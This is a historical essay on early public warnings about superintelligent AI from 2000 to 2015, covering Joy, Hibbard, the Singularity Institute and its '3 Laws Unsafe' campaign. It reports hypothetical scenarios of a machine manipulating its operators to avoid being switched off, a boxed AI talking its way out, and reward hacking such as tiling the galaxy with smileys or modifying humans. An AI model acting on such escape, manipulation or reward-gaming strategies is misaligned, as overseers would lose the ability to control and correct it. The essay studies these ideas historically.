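# Early public campaigns about the danger of superintelligent AI, 2000 to 2015

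## The argument about superintelligence and the terms used by its early advocates

Between 2000 and early 2015, a small number of activists, bloggers and non-profit staff tried to convince the public that machines more intelligent than people could end humanity. Their subject was superintelligence, a machine much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They regarded it as an existential risk, a threat that could kill all of humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Some of the futures they feared fit the second part of that definition, because they leave people alive but powerless.

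The central organisation in these campaigns was the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its main thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had no formal education after high school and had been writing about the subject online since his teens. He wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, a self-improving AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans, rather than to stop AI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that the institute did not know when the decisive change would come, and that intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed.

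### Four premises

Different advocates put the argument differently, but it comes down to four premises.

1. Machines can exceed human intelligence. The machine need not be conscious or think as people do. It only has to outperform them.
2. Such a machine could improve itself. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work also beats them at designing machines. Its successor would be better at the job again. The hypothesis that this would start a rapid chain of self-improvement is called the intelligence explosion.
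3. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Being good at reaching an end is one thing and having a decent end is another, so a very able machine could pursue a badly chosen goal very well. It would not need to hate anyone.
4. A capable system with the wrong goals could not be stopped. People would try to switch it off or correct it, and a system that plans better than they do would see this coming.

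The argument concludes only that catastrophe could happen. How likely it is depends on one's confidence in each premise, and a reader can accept the first three and still think the fourth far too strong. Premise 2 is also less essential than its fame suggests. If ordinary engineers built a superintelligence slowly, the problems described in premises 3 and 4 would remain. A fast explosion would take away the time to notice and repair a mistake.

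### From Butler to Vinge

These ideas were all old by 2000. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from 2011, compiled a timeline of them, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), and found that they had grown gradually over many decades as people passed them on.

His first entry is *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent to a Christchurch newspaper under the name "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He wrote that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants, and that people were giving machines more self-regulating power every day. He predicted that humans would in time be "the inferior race", and he ended by demanding the destruction of every machine. It is hard to know how seriously to take this demand, since the letter also contains a joke about the courtship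 of steam engines. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly rather than exterminate them, much as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines would depend on human labour to feed and repair them. His remedy is an early and extreme case of relinquishment, the later name for the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to give up developing certain dangerous technologies.

Alan Turing raised the question of control in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which he allowed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by cutting the power "at strategic moments", but said that the species would still feel greatly humbled.

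The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied premise 2. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for what would follow. Later advocates constantly cited him as the source of the warning, although he wanted the machine built. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the century ended. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain to people how they could control it. That condition contains the whole safety problem, but MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*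 ends its quotation of the passage just before it.

Extracts in Muehlhauser's timeline show that Good did worry about the danger in other writings. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1970 he had described how a machine could get around Turing's power switch. It could recommend its own operators, advise that they be paid well, and prefer older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, then later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch that of politicians, and he called for an association to study the matter.

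Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, gave the idea its popular name. He presented his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA, and a version later ran in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the Singularity because past that point "our models must be discarded". In this literature, the word usually means the moment when smarter-than-human intelligence appears and prediction becomes unreliable, but it has other senses. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of a singularity in the ordinary acceleration of progress. Yudkowsky used the word in 1996 for Good's intelligence explosion, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012)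 treated the two terms as interchangeable.

Vinge's essay is gloomier than Good's paper. Vinge named physical extinction as one possibility and thought it might not be the scariest. He did not believe that laws could prevent the Singularity, because he thought each advance offered such a great economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else made it first. But he thought people still had some choice, since they would set the initial conditions. He also thought that enhancing human minds through networks and interfaces might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI.

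### Evans and Warwick reach a wider public

While Good wrote for specialists, Christopher Evans, a British psychologist and computer scientist, wrote for the general public. His book *The Mighty Micro* (1979) may contain the earliest popular discussion of superintelligent machines. It became a six-part television series the same year, as the blog Afflictor recalled in *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway* (2013). Evans's best-known forecasts, though, were that whole libraries would fit in the space of one book, the working week would fall to twenty hours and people would retire at fifty. Hillary (1981), in *In love with a computer*, a newspaper review of the paperback, highlighted his closing question, which was whether superintelligent computers might find great intelligence unpleasant and decide to limit their own development. A review of the American edition in the magazine *Reason*,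 *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, covers industry, trade unions and the shrinking of the state but never mentions superintelligence. Neither reviewer reports a warning of extinction. Evans brought the idea to a large audience, but it would be an exaggeration to call him an early campaigner.

In September 1995 Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading University, gave a warning to the British Association, a body that promotes science to the public. He said that a computer matching some human thinking abilities would exist within fifty years and that the worst outcome was that "machines take over". *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995), the *Independent*'s report on the talk, mentioned Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator in its second sentence. This is framing, which means presenting an issue through a familiar story or comparison that shapes how an audience understands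 it. Warwick's publisher used the same framing in the blurb for *March of the Machines* (1997), which promised to show how the Terminator could become reality. The blurb said that Warwick's robots, then credited with the brain power of a wasp, could be as intelligent as humans in ten years. It also announced a demand for an anti-proliferation treaty.

Warwick's own prediction was closer to Butler's image of humans as livestock than to the film. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) foresaw "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets". To readers who would suggest pulling the plug, he replied that nobody could switch off the Internet because it was too big and people depended on it too much. *Reason*'s reviewer had found nothing to fear in Evans, but according to Salon (1999), Warwick was by then the futurist British newspapers were most likely to quote on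 computers conquering the world.

### Which premises the critics rejected

The best-known objections were to premise 1. The mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both argued against machine minds, and Vinge conceded that if either was right, the Singularity might never come. He also took the hardware question seriously. At a workshop in 1992, most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave the machines of the day ten orders of magnitude short. Warwick granted that machines might never be conscious as humans are, but insisted that they could outthink people anyway. His reply addresses the objection about consciousness, but not the doubt that a computer can ever match human performance.

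Premise 2, the intelligence explosion, had attracted little explicit criticism by 1993. When a reader accused Muehlhauser of cherry-picking, Muehlhauser asked for any earlier critique of the idea, and the reader replied that people don't bother to rebut an idea until it becomes popular. That explanation has some merit. The economist Robin Hanson later became the main opponent among people who took the subject seriously. He expected a gradual process rather than a sudden explosion.

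Butler's letter in effect denies premise 3, since he expected the machines to be free of evil passions and to have every reason to be kind. But he expected this kindness because the machines would depend on humans, and he admitted that this reason would lapse if they ever learned to reproduce without human help. Warwick made the same comparison with animals but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that people are not "nice and generous" to less intelligent creatures, so they cannot count on machines to treat them any better.

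Critics of premise 4 made two different points. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat, but held that people could confine them physically or bind them with rules, and so use their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would seem like about five minutes to the masters, and sooner or later the prisoner would offer some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. The story is persuasive about speed, but it assumes that the masters ask for advice and act on it.

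The other point came from Andrew (1999), in a review of *In the Mind of the Machine*, the revised edition of Warwick's book. Andrew argued that a takeover was less likely because a breakaway faction of machines would face humans aided by loyal machines, never an unaided human brain. This objection depends on premise 2, since the loyal machines can hold the others in check if many machines improve at a similar pace, but not if one gets far ahead within days. Andrew was more worried about more mundane disasters, such as over-dependence on reliable systems that then fail.

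Some AI researchers rejected the argument without addressing its individual premises. In December 2000, just before Warwick gave the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures for children, the committee of Britain's largest AI society published a protest. Writing for the committee in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) said that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's predictions, and compared such forecasters to astrologers drawing on astronomy. He put Penrose in the same class for saying that computers would never be intelligent. The committee offered no forecast of its own because its policy was to make no long-term predictions.

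### The Three Laws and machine ethics

Drexler's second safeguard, building rules into the machine, already had a famous version in the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov set out in his 1942 story "Runaround". The laws apply in order of priority. Under the First Law, a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

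Asimov wrote the laws as a source of plots. He was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers, and rules that seemed foolproof gave him better puzzles, because each story could reveal a new flaw. In "Little Lost Robot", engineers delete the clause about inaction because their robots keep dragging people away from harmless doses of radiation. A robot without that clause could drop a heavy weight over someone's head, knowing it could catch the weight, and then decide not to. Asimov later said that rational people would have to govern robots by the laws, so he did not regard them purely as a plot device.

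Vinge also objected that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous machine. The FAQ from Yudkowsky's institute covers the hope that rules could make a machine safe, under the question of whether one can just program a superintelligence not to harm people.

From about 2000, machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave ethically, dealt mostly with systems of limited ability. Its practitioners use the term "artificial moral agent" for a system that takes moral considerations into account when it acts. Such a system need not be anywhere near superintelligent, and for years the literatures on machine ethics and superintelligence had little contact.

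### The extropians list and public advocacy

Several of the later advocates first met on the extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. The extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. They discussed freezing the dead for later revival and copying minds into computers as readily as they discussed AI. Yudkowsky joined as a teenager. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, joined in 1995, and Hanson was also on the list. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay. Thirteen did, including Yudkowsky, whose disagreement with another commenter prompted him to start drafting his first long work on AI design.

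Public advocacy means deliberate attempts to persuade people outside a research field. Warwick's book qualifies, as do the Singularity Institute's websites and popular talks, but not its technical papers. Vinge's essay is a borderline case because it was a symposium paper that also appeared in a magazine. Good's paper in *Advances in Computers* and e-mail arguments among enthusiasts do not qualify, although both influenced the later campaigns. The early list is also excluded because, according to Muehlhauser, its subscribers had agreed to keep it private.

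## 2000 to 2005: renounce, regulate or build safely

The people who warned the public about superintelligence between 2000 and 2005 differed mainly over the remedy. Bill Joy asked scientists and the public to give up the research. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, asked voters to demand control over machines' goals. The newly founded Singularity Institute asked programmers and donors to help it build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, expected people to go to war over whether to build superintelligence.

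### Joy's call to relinquish

Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a leading computer maker, and had earlier led the design of an influential version of the Unix operating system. *Wired* made his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" its cover story in April 2000. By October, he was following it up with at least one article or public talk a week, according to a Princeton newspaper (Dixon 2000).

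Joy started from a prediction by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that a personal computer would match the processing power of a human brain around 2020. He accepted this kind of extrapolation but did not share Kurzweil's optimism. He expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030. He grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter atom by atom. All three could produce things that copy themselves, so an accident could spread. They also required only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, so a small group could cause a disaster that previously only a state could have caused. Joy thought it a small step from one intelligent machine to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. His argument concerns reproduction more than superior intelligence, and superintelligence is only part of his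 wider warning.

Joy's remedy was relinquishment, meaning that humanity should agree on where it wanted to go and then decide which research to give up. His model was the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957, though he complained that they had started about fifteen years too late. Dixon noted that Joy offered few other practical measures. Joy also weakened his own case by observing that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied and need no mining. Nuclear treaties work partly because inspectors can look for the material, and they would have much less to look for under a ban on knowledge.

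Some critics called Joy's position neo-Luddite, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The label fits him badly, and not all of his opponents used it. Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Duguid, a social researcher, wrote that Joy was "no luddite" but an awe-inspiring technologist everyone should listen to. They objected that he saw a technological juggernaut and could not see any controls on it. In a later version of their reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they blamed the tunnel vision of technological prophecy, which leaves out how society tempers a technology as it develops.

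Other replies focused on whether relinquishment was possible. Kurzweil (2000) argued in the trade paper *Interactive Week* that the technologies were inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters in MIT's *Technology Review*, the two men disagreed about how to predict the future, but both rejected Joy's conclusion. Max More, a leading extropian, called relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) and accused Joy of ignoring everyone who had studied the subject before him.

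More's second complaint is partly fair, since Vinge had explained in 1993 why he thought a ban would fail. But Joy reached people whom Vinge and the extropians had not. Kurzweil conceded that the warnings, although not entirely new, attracted attention because of Joy's credibility. The Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler chaired, praised a rebuttal by the journalist Virginia Postrel and lamented that she would not get a tenth of Joy's media coverage.

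### Hibbard's appeal to voters

Hibbard's usual subject was data visualisation. In 2000 Kurzweil gave a keynote speech at Siggraph, the main computer graphics conference, which was so popular that the organisers invited him back the next day to continue. Hibbard took this as a sign of interest and devoted his next column in the magazine *Computer Graphics* to the same topic. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, where Kurzweil had said thirty, and machines far more intelligent than people shortly afterwards.

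He agreed with Joy that such machines were dangerous, but thought no democracy would ban them because the prospect of wealth without work was too tempting. He thought voters would accept regulation, however, as they accept safety rules for cars and household chemicals, because such rules make the products serve them better. His proposed rule was that intelligent machines must unconditionally love all humans.

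Hibbard used "love" to mean something he thought engineers could build. He rejected Asimov's laws because laws are ambiguous and need interpreting, and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would act like a lawyer looking for loopholes. He proposed shaping the machine's motives instead, through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour brings it the most reward. A machine rewarded for human happiness would want people to be happy and would not need rules to restrain it.

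Hibbard saw several problems with his own idea. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so his model was a mother who values each child and gives most attention to the one who needs it. A machine that wanted human company might force itself on people who preferred to be alone, so he thought it better to reward the machine when people wanted to be with it. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values in their own interest. He extended the principle to people who might one day move their minds into machines. Because humans are selfish, he argued, anyone who wanted that much intelligence would have to accept the same built-in love of others.

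Four years later, Hibbard developed the political half of the column into a programme in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), which he submitted to a symposium on machine ethics. Its central thesis is that public education and "a broad public movement" are needed to regulate the design of intelligent machines. He argued that lobbyists settle the issues the public does not care about. He worried about investment by financial traders and the military, though he considered their motives at the time relatively innocent. He wanted the movement to watch their projects and demand regulation once the machines passed human intelligence.

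He wanted public money for regulated research, so that it could outcompete outlaw projects, and international treaties to spread both the rules and the benefits. He also argued against Joy that dangerous technologies would become easier to build out of a government's sight, and that regulated superintelligent machines would be good at detecting them. He concluded that the safest course was to develop those machines first, under regulation. This argument works only if the regulated machines are safe.

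Hibbard hardly mentioned extinction in this programme. He listed nine threats and opportunities that would compete for public attention, including total unemployment, an idle population, easier wars and addictive virtual reality. The closest to the Singularity Institute's fear was that machines might rule or own the world, though he thought they would more likely do so on behalf of a human elite. He wanted to protect social equality, which he thought depends on people being roughly equal in intelligence.

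Hibbard also looked for an issue that could bring the subject into ordinary politics, and chose American pensions. The Social Security trustees, who make projections for 75 years ahead, expected annual productivity growth to fall from 2.8% to 1.6% and the fund to run out by 2041. If the AI researchers Hibbard cited were right, productivity would soar within those 75 years and almost no jobs would remain. Nobody had raised this in the pensions debate. He supposed that politicians were afraid of ridicule, did not know of such forecasts, or did not believe them.

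Hibbard's plan depended on voters having time to form an opinion. He admitted that if an intelligence explosion followed soon after intelligent machines began to affect the public, whoever controlled the machines might control the world before then. He hoped for a delay, because complex technologies always meet unforeseen problems and a superintelligence would have to learn about the human world through long contact with it, which would be hard to hide.

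De Garis had no such confidence in democratic politics. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he used the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a godlike machine vastly more intelligent than any person. He expected humanity to divide into Cosmists, who want to build artilects even at the risk of human extinction, and Terrans, who want to prevent it. Late in the 21st century, the Terrans would attack the Cosmists to stop them, and billions would die. In this forecast, an attempt to enforce something like Joy's relinquishment starts the war. The forecast depends on both camps becoming large and unwilling to compromise.

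### The Singularity Institute and its first publications

The Singularity Institute began as a plan to build superintelligence, and warning about the danger was one part of that plan. Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000, aged 20, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins), according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a volunteer-written wiki. They wrote on their tax form that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky had published *The Plan to Singularity* at the start of that year. According to the timeline, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

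The Institute's audience was very small at first. A mailing list called SL4 had opened in February 2000 for discussion of superintelligence, transhumanism and existential risk. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future people can contemplate calmly, so newcomers could gather that beginners' questions were unwelcome. The Institute started to accept donations in April 2001, after it obtained tax-exempt status. That July it launched a project to write a new programming language for AI, which it cancelled in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and mentioned a planned book on rationality that might attract talent. The Institute did not appoint a director of advocacy until April 2004, a few months before it launched its Asimov website.

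*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was the Institute's main statement of its position in these years. Yudkowsky required a Friendly AI to stay friendly even if it improved far past the human level. Its design therefore could not rely on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false, since neither would last as the machine became more intelligent. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force.

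He argued that popular stories misled people about AI. Writers imagine AIs as enemies who may revolt, allies who may betray us, or comrades whose affection may fail, and he traced all of these plots to human social instincts that a machine would not automatically have. He therefore expected the danger to come from design mistakes, not resentment. In the headings of his policy chapter, he marked regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support", meaning help for the right projects, with a plus sign. He thus disagreed with both Joy and Hibbard.

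*Creating Friendly AI* was difficult reading for the public. Yudkowsky described it as nearly book-length, and the glossary alone runs to 46 pages in the edition that MIRI later issued. He had invented much of the vocabulary, and section titles include "Wisdom Tournaments", "Shaper/Anchor Semantics" and "Singularity-Safing". He asked academics and futurists for comments and printed endorsements from Drexler and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. But he cited few other authors and used his own theory of AI as background, so a university researcher would have found little to connect the work with an existing field. In June 2006, in a message that Hibbard (2006) quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to a new chapter. A week later he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in the older work that he would still call correct, except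 perhaps a standard piece of probability theory.

In 2002 Yudkowsky also tried to answer people who shared Drexler's hope of confining a superintelligence, using role-plays he called the AI-box experiment. By his account, he played an AI sealed in a computer and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. They typed to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not freed him by the end, Yudkowsky paid him $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Under the rules he wrote down afterwards, the release had to be voluntary, so a trick did not count, and he could not offer real money for it. The timeline records that Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, David McFadzean in July 2002 and Carl Shulman in August 2005. The players agreed to reveal only the outcome and never published transcripts, so outsiders cannot judge what persuaded the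 gatekeepers. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### The machine rewarded for smiles

Hibbard was on SL4 too, and he and Yudkowsky had a long dispute over a single technical passage in Hibbard's 2001 column. In it, Hibbard proposed to build a love of humans into machines in two stages. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more complex machines as their values, so that a happy person counts as a reward and an unhappy one as a punishment.

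Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about it on the list in December 2002. Yudkowsky (2002) objected to the word "machine" for something millions of times smarter than a human. He also wanted a design that would remain stable when the AI could rewrite every part of itself. He complained that Hibbard was asking for too little by seeking a defence against fears of AI, when one could aim for a better morality than evolution had given people. Hibbard answered that his book was not defensive, since it described a heaven on earth.

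Other list members, or perhaps Yudkowsky, then objected that a machine with these values might manufacture huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard reported the objection in his 2005 paper and called it absurd, because it assumes that people are better than a superintelligence at recognising a human being.

Yudkowsky made the objection in a chapter he circulated in June 2006, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which was published two years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He used Hibbard's passage as his example of technical failure, where a program does not do what its programmer thinks it does. A machine rewarded for recognisable smiles could get far more reward by covering the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces than by making anyone happy. When Hibbard protested, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that he had singled him out for having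 published the idea. Yudkowsky said it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, although Hibbard called the piece a column.

Hibbard replied that the example contradicts itself, because it requires a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a person. He asked Yudkowsky to choose between claiming that reinforcement learning cannot produce intelligence, and so is no threat, and claiming that it can produce intelligence but never safe intelligence. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general way of describing how a system's motives relate to its means, with one primitive kind of neural network.

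Yudkowsky answered on 12 June 2006. Three days later, Hibbard (2006) quoted the answer at length and replied point by point in a message headed *Re: Two draft papers*. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley from a smiling human. A simple program can do that by checking whether two images are identical. The question was whether the superintelligence would put them in different classes, and that information is not in the images.

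In his example, a machine learns from three pictures of human smiles marked "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked "minus". After it becomes superintelligent, it meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smileys. The fifteen training pictures contain no smileys, so they fit both a rule that counts only human smiles as plus and a rule that counts anything shaped like a smile.

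There are 2^*N* ways to sort *N* distinguishable pictures into plus and minus, and labeling *k* of them still leaves 2^(*N*−*k*) possible rules. Which of these a machine adopts depends on how it was disposed to learn before it saw any data. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an old and possibly apocryphal story about an army neural network that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He wrote that even a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same photographs.

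Hibbard replied that people face the same problem and solve it. They learn one another's categories well enough to communicate, and practically everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human. A machine would learn to agree too if it were rewarded for agreeing with people while it learned to classify. This was the point of the revision he had published in 2004. In Yudkowsky's summary, the revised machine has two layers. In the first, people's agreement or disagreement continually corrects its definition of happiness. In the second, it is rewarded for behaviour that leads to happiness as so defined. Hibbard now rejected the hard-wiring in his 2001 paper, and wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from that paper.

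Yudkowsky thought the second design had the same flaw as the first. Instead of smileys, the machine could make tiny molecular loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard's only reply to that passage was that he had never proposed ordinary neural networks as the route to intelligence.

Yudkowsky had the better argument about the 2001 design. Its happiness detector comes from simpler machines and is then fixed, so the system's later intelligence does not improve it. A superintelligence could know exactly what people mean by happiness and still be rewarded for whatever the old detector classifies as happiness. Hibbard answered that a detector built in the age of superintelligence would be better than human observers. Such a detector would make fewer mistakes on familiar cases, but that gives little assurance about objects that a powerful machine designs to set it off.

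The revised design is harder to dismiss because constant correction by people would catch many errors that a fixed detector would keep, at least while the machine depends on those people and they can see what it is doing. But the designers still have to specify what counts as agreement, which is the loudspeaker problem. Yudkowsky showed that a machine can learn the wrong rule from correct training examples, but not that a system that learns from human judgement will probably pick a disastrous one. Neither man ran an experiment.

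Hibbard eventually gave up his design for another reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he wrote that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. This could happen even if the AI recognised satisfaction correctly, because the modified people really would be satisfied. Hibbard credited the general point to two other AI researchers, Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still considered the smiley-face argument an error and declared it moot.

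In the same note Hibbard recalled that he had written the column mainly about the political problem and had described the technical solution only informally. But the political problem depends on the technical one, because a law that requires machines to love people needs a test of whether a given machine does. After five years of argument, Hibbard had no definition of that love that satisfied his critics.

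## 2004: the "3 Laws Unsafe" campaign and the film I, Robot

In the spring of 2004 the Singularity Institute began preparing a campaign for people who did not read AI mailing lists. 20th Century Fox was due to release *I, Robot*, an action film starring Will Smith, on 16 July. The film took its title from Asimov's 1950 story collection, and its plot depends on the Three Laws of Robotics. The Institute wanted to use the film's publicity to persuade people that the laws would not make real machines safe.

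### The call for helpers and the launch

The Singularity Institute's *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), an appeal for helpers that a blogger copied on 10 May, described Asimov's laws as "a popular view of how to construct moral AI". The staff hoped to "advance the Asimov tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws". Tyler Emerson, who had become executive director in March, repeated the appeal eight days later. In *The SIAI Voice*, the Institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004) asked for designers, writers, and promoters who could raise the site's ranking in searches for words connected with the film.

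The Institute had very little money for the campaign, while the film it hoped to use had cost more than $100 million to make. The bulletin thanked nine donors for March and April, one of whom gave $7,000 of the roughly $9,000 total. Emerson was also looking for people to match up to $10,000 in donations towards "a subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. Volunteers met in an online chat room on Sunday evenings.

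The site opened at asimovlaws.com on 14 July, according to a Wikipedia article that a blog reproduced as *Yudkowsky* (2005). The press release, *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004), came a day later. It promised articles by several authors, weekly poll questions, a free newsletter, a blog about the film and the laws, and a reading list on AI, accelerating change, cognitive science and nanotechnology.

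Emerson called the film a chance "to engage more people about the perils and promise of strong AI research" (strong AI is AI with general intelligence like a person's). He said that the constraints it portrayed looked extremely dangerous, and that the Institute was working instead on "a mind that is humane in nature". Michael Anissimov, the part-time advocacy director, wanted "more considerate thinkers" to join the discussion of AI ethics and strategy. He admitted that AI had "a dubious history of false starts", but thought that growing computing power and knowledge of the brain would very likely produce it eventually. He credited Kurzweil and Joy with informing the public, without mentioning that Joy wanted to stop the research the Institute hoped to do, and said that much more awareness was needed.

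The release never mentions human extinction. Its closing paragraph describes how enhanced intelligence could help with disease, poverty and hunger. Someone who read only the release would have learned that the Three Laws were a poor safeguard, but not that the Institute thought a badly designed AI could kill everyone.

### How the announcement travelled

Emerson sent the news to Slashdot, a popular discussion site for programmers, on the day the film opened. The editors combined his paragraph with a review by a reader, Rob Carr, in a post titled *I, Robot Hits the Theaters* (2004). Boing Boing, a widely read blog, printed Emerson's announcement the same day without comment. The Foresight Institute also ran the text as he had submitted it. On Physics Forums, a user called Ontoplankton recommended the campaign site's articles and asked for opinions. The blogger who had copied the May appeal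 reposted the Singularity Institute's press release on 17 July.

Nearly all of these items repeat Emerson's wording, including his question whether the laws "are truly reasonable". He had good access to technology websites, but none of the editors had looked into the matter independently.

The Institute also tried to reach people who were not online. It asked anyone seeing the film that weekend to print and hand out a "3 Laws Unsafe" flyer, and predicted that if hundreds of people did so, awareness of AI ethics "should increase significantly". A Slashdot reader who found the request imagined using it as a chat-up line, inviting someone to coffee to talk about artificial intelligence ethics.

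Most of the articles on asimovlaws.com are unavailable, because neither the site nor its archived copies would open in 2026. A Slashdot reader quoted a sentence from one of them, "One Law To Rule Them All" by Michael Ames, apparently the volunteer who set up the Institute's Canadian branch in 2004. Ames argued that the First Law's clause about inaction, if fully implemented, would turn humanity into "a clutch of coddled infants".

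### The case against the Three Laws

Anissimov made a fuller case on his own website, Accelerating Future. In a glossary entry there, *Asimov Laws* (2004), he called it amazing that people still took the laws seriously as a strategy for creating AI. He judged them too simplistic, open to varying interpretations, "anthropocentrically biased" and adversarial, and said they hide a great deal of complexity. The entry is a single paragraph with no examples, but people discussing the campaign gave many.

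The criticism that the laws are too simple is clearest in cases where they give a robot no answer. One Slashdot reader imagined a burning building that might still have someone inside. The First Law outranks the Third, so the robot must sacrifice itself to save a person, but the laws don't specify how likely it must be that a person is there. They also don't settle conflicts between people with an equal right to command. In another of the reader's examples, two children keep a robot busy for hours by telling it to pick up a broom and not to pick it up.

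Even a complete set of rules can be ambiguous, because it has to be put into words. When the May appeal reached the extropians' chat list, Mike Lorrey pointed out that a sufficiently advanced AI could decide it was no longer a robot but a god, and that the laws of robotics no longer applied to it. Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, answered that a designer could easily avoid this by writing "this unit" instead of "a robot". The rule would then bind the machine whatever it thought it was. It would also cover any other robots the machine built and controlled, since harm done by them would count as indirect harm. Tymes acknowledged that he had to leave "harm" and "human being" undefined.

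Most of the hidden complexity is in those two words. Anissimov wrote that the laws look like "semantic primitives", ideas so basic that they need no definition, because people understand them without effort. A programmer would have to spell out everything that people leave unsaid. Slashdot readers soon found hard cases, such as a robot that might snatch a cigarette from a smoker's mouth or pick up a pedestrian to protect the ligaments in their knees. If harm includes mental harm, the robot also has to choose which culture's standards to apply, since many American conservatives think that pictures of nudity damage children and people elsewhere do not.

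Anissimov thought the laws' supporters were biased towards the human case in that they pictured an AI as a kind of person. He listed three assumptions that he considered false: that an AI could never become an independent moral agent, let alone a kinder one than humans; that AIs would always be mechanical in appearance and thought; and that making an AI friendly to humans is much like coercing a human into friendliness. The laws forbid what a master might fear from a servant, such as violence and disobedience. Yudkowsky had criticised this habit of thought in *Creating Friendly AI*.

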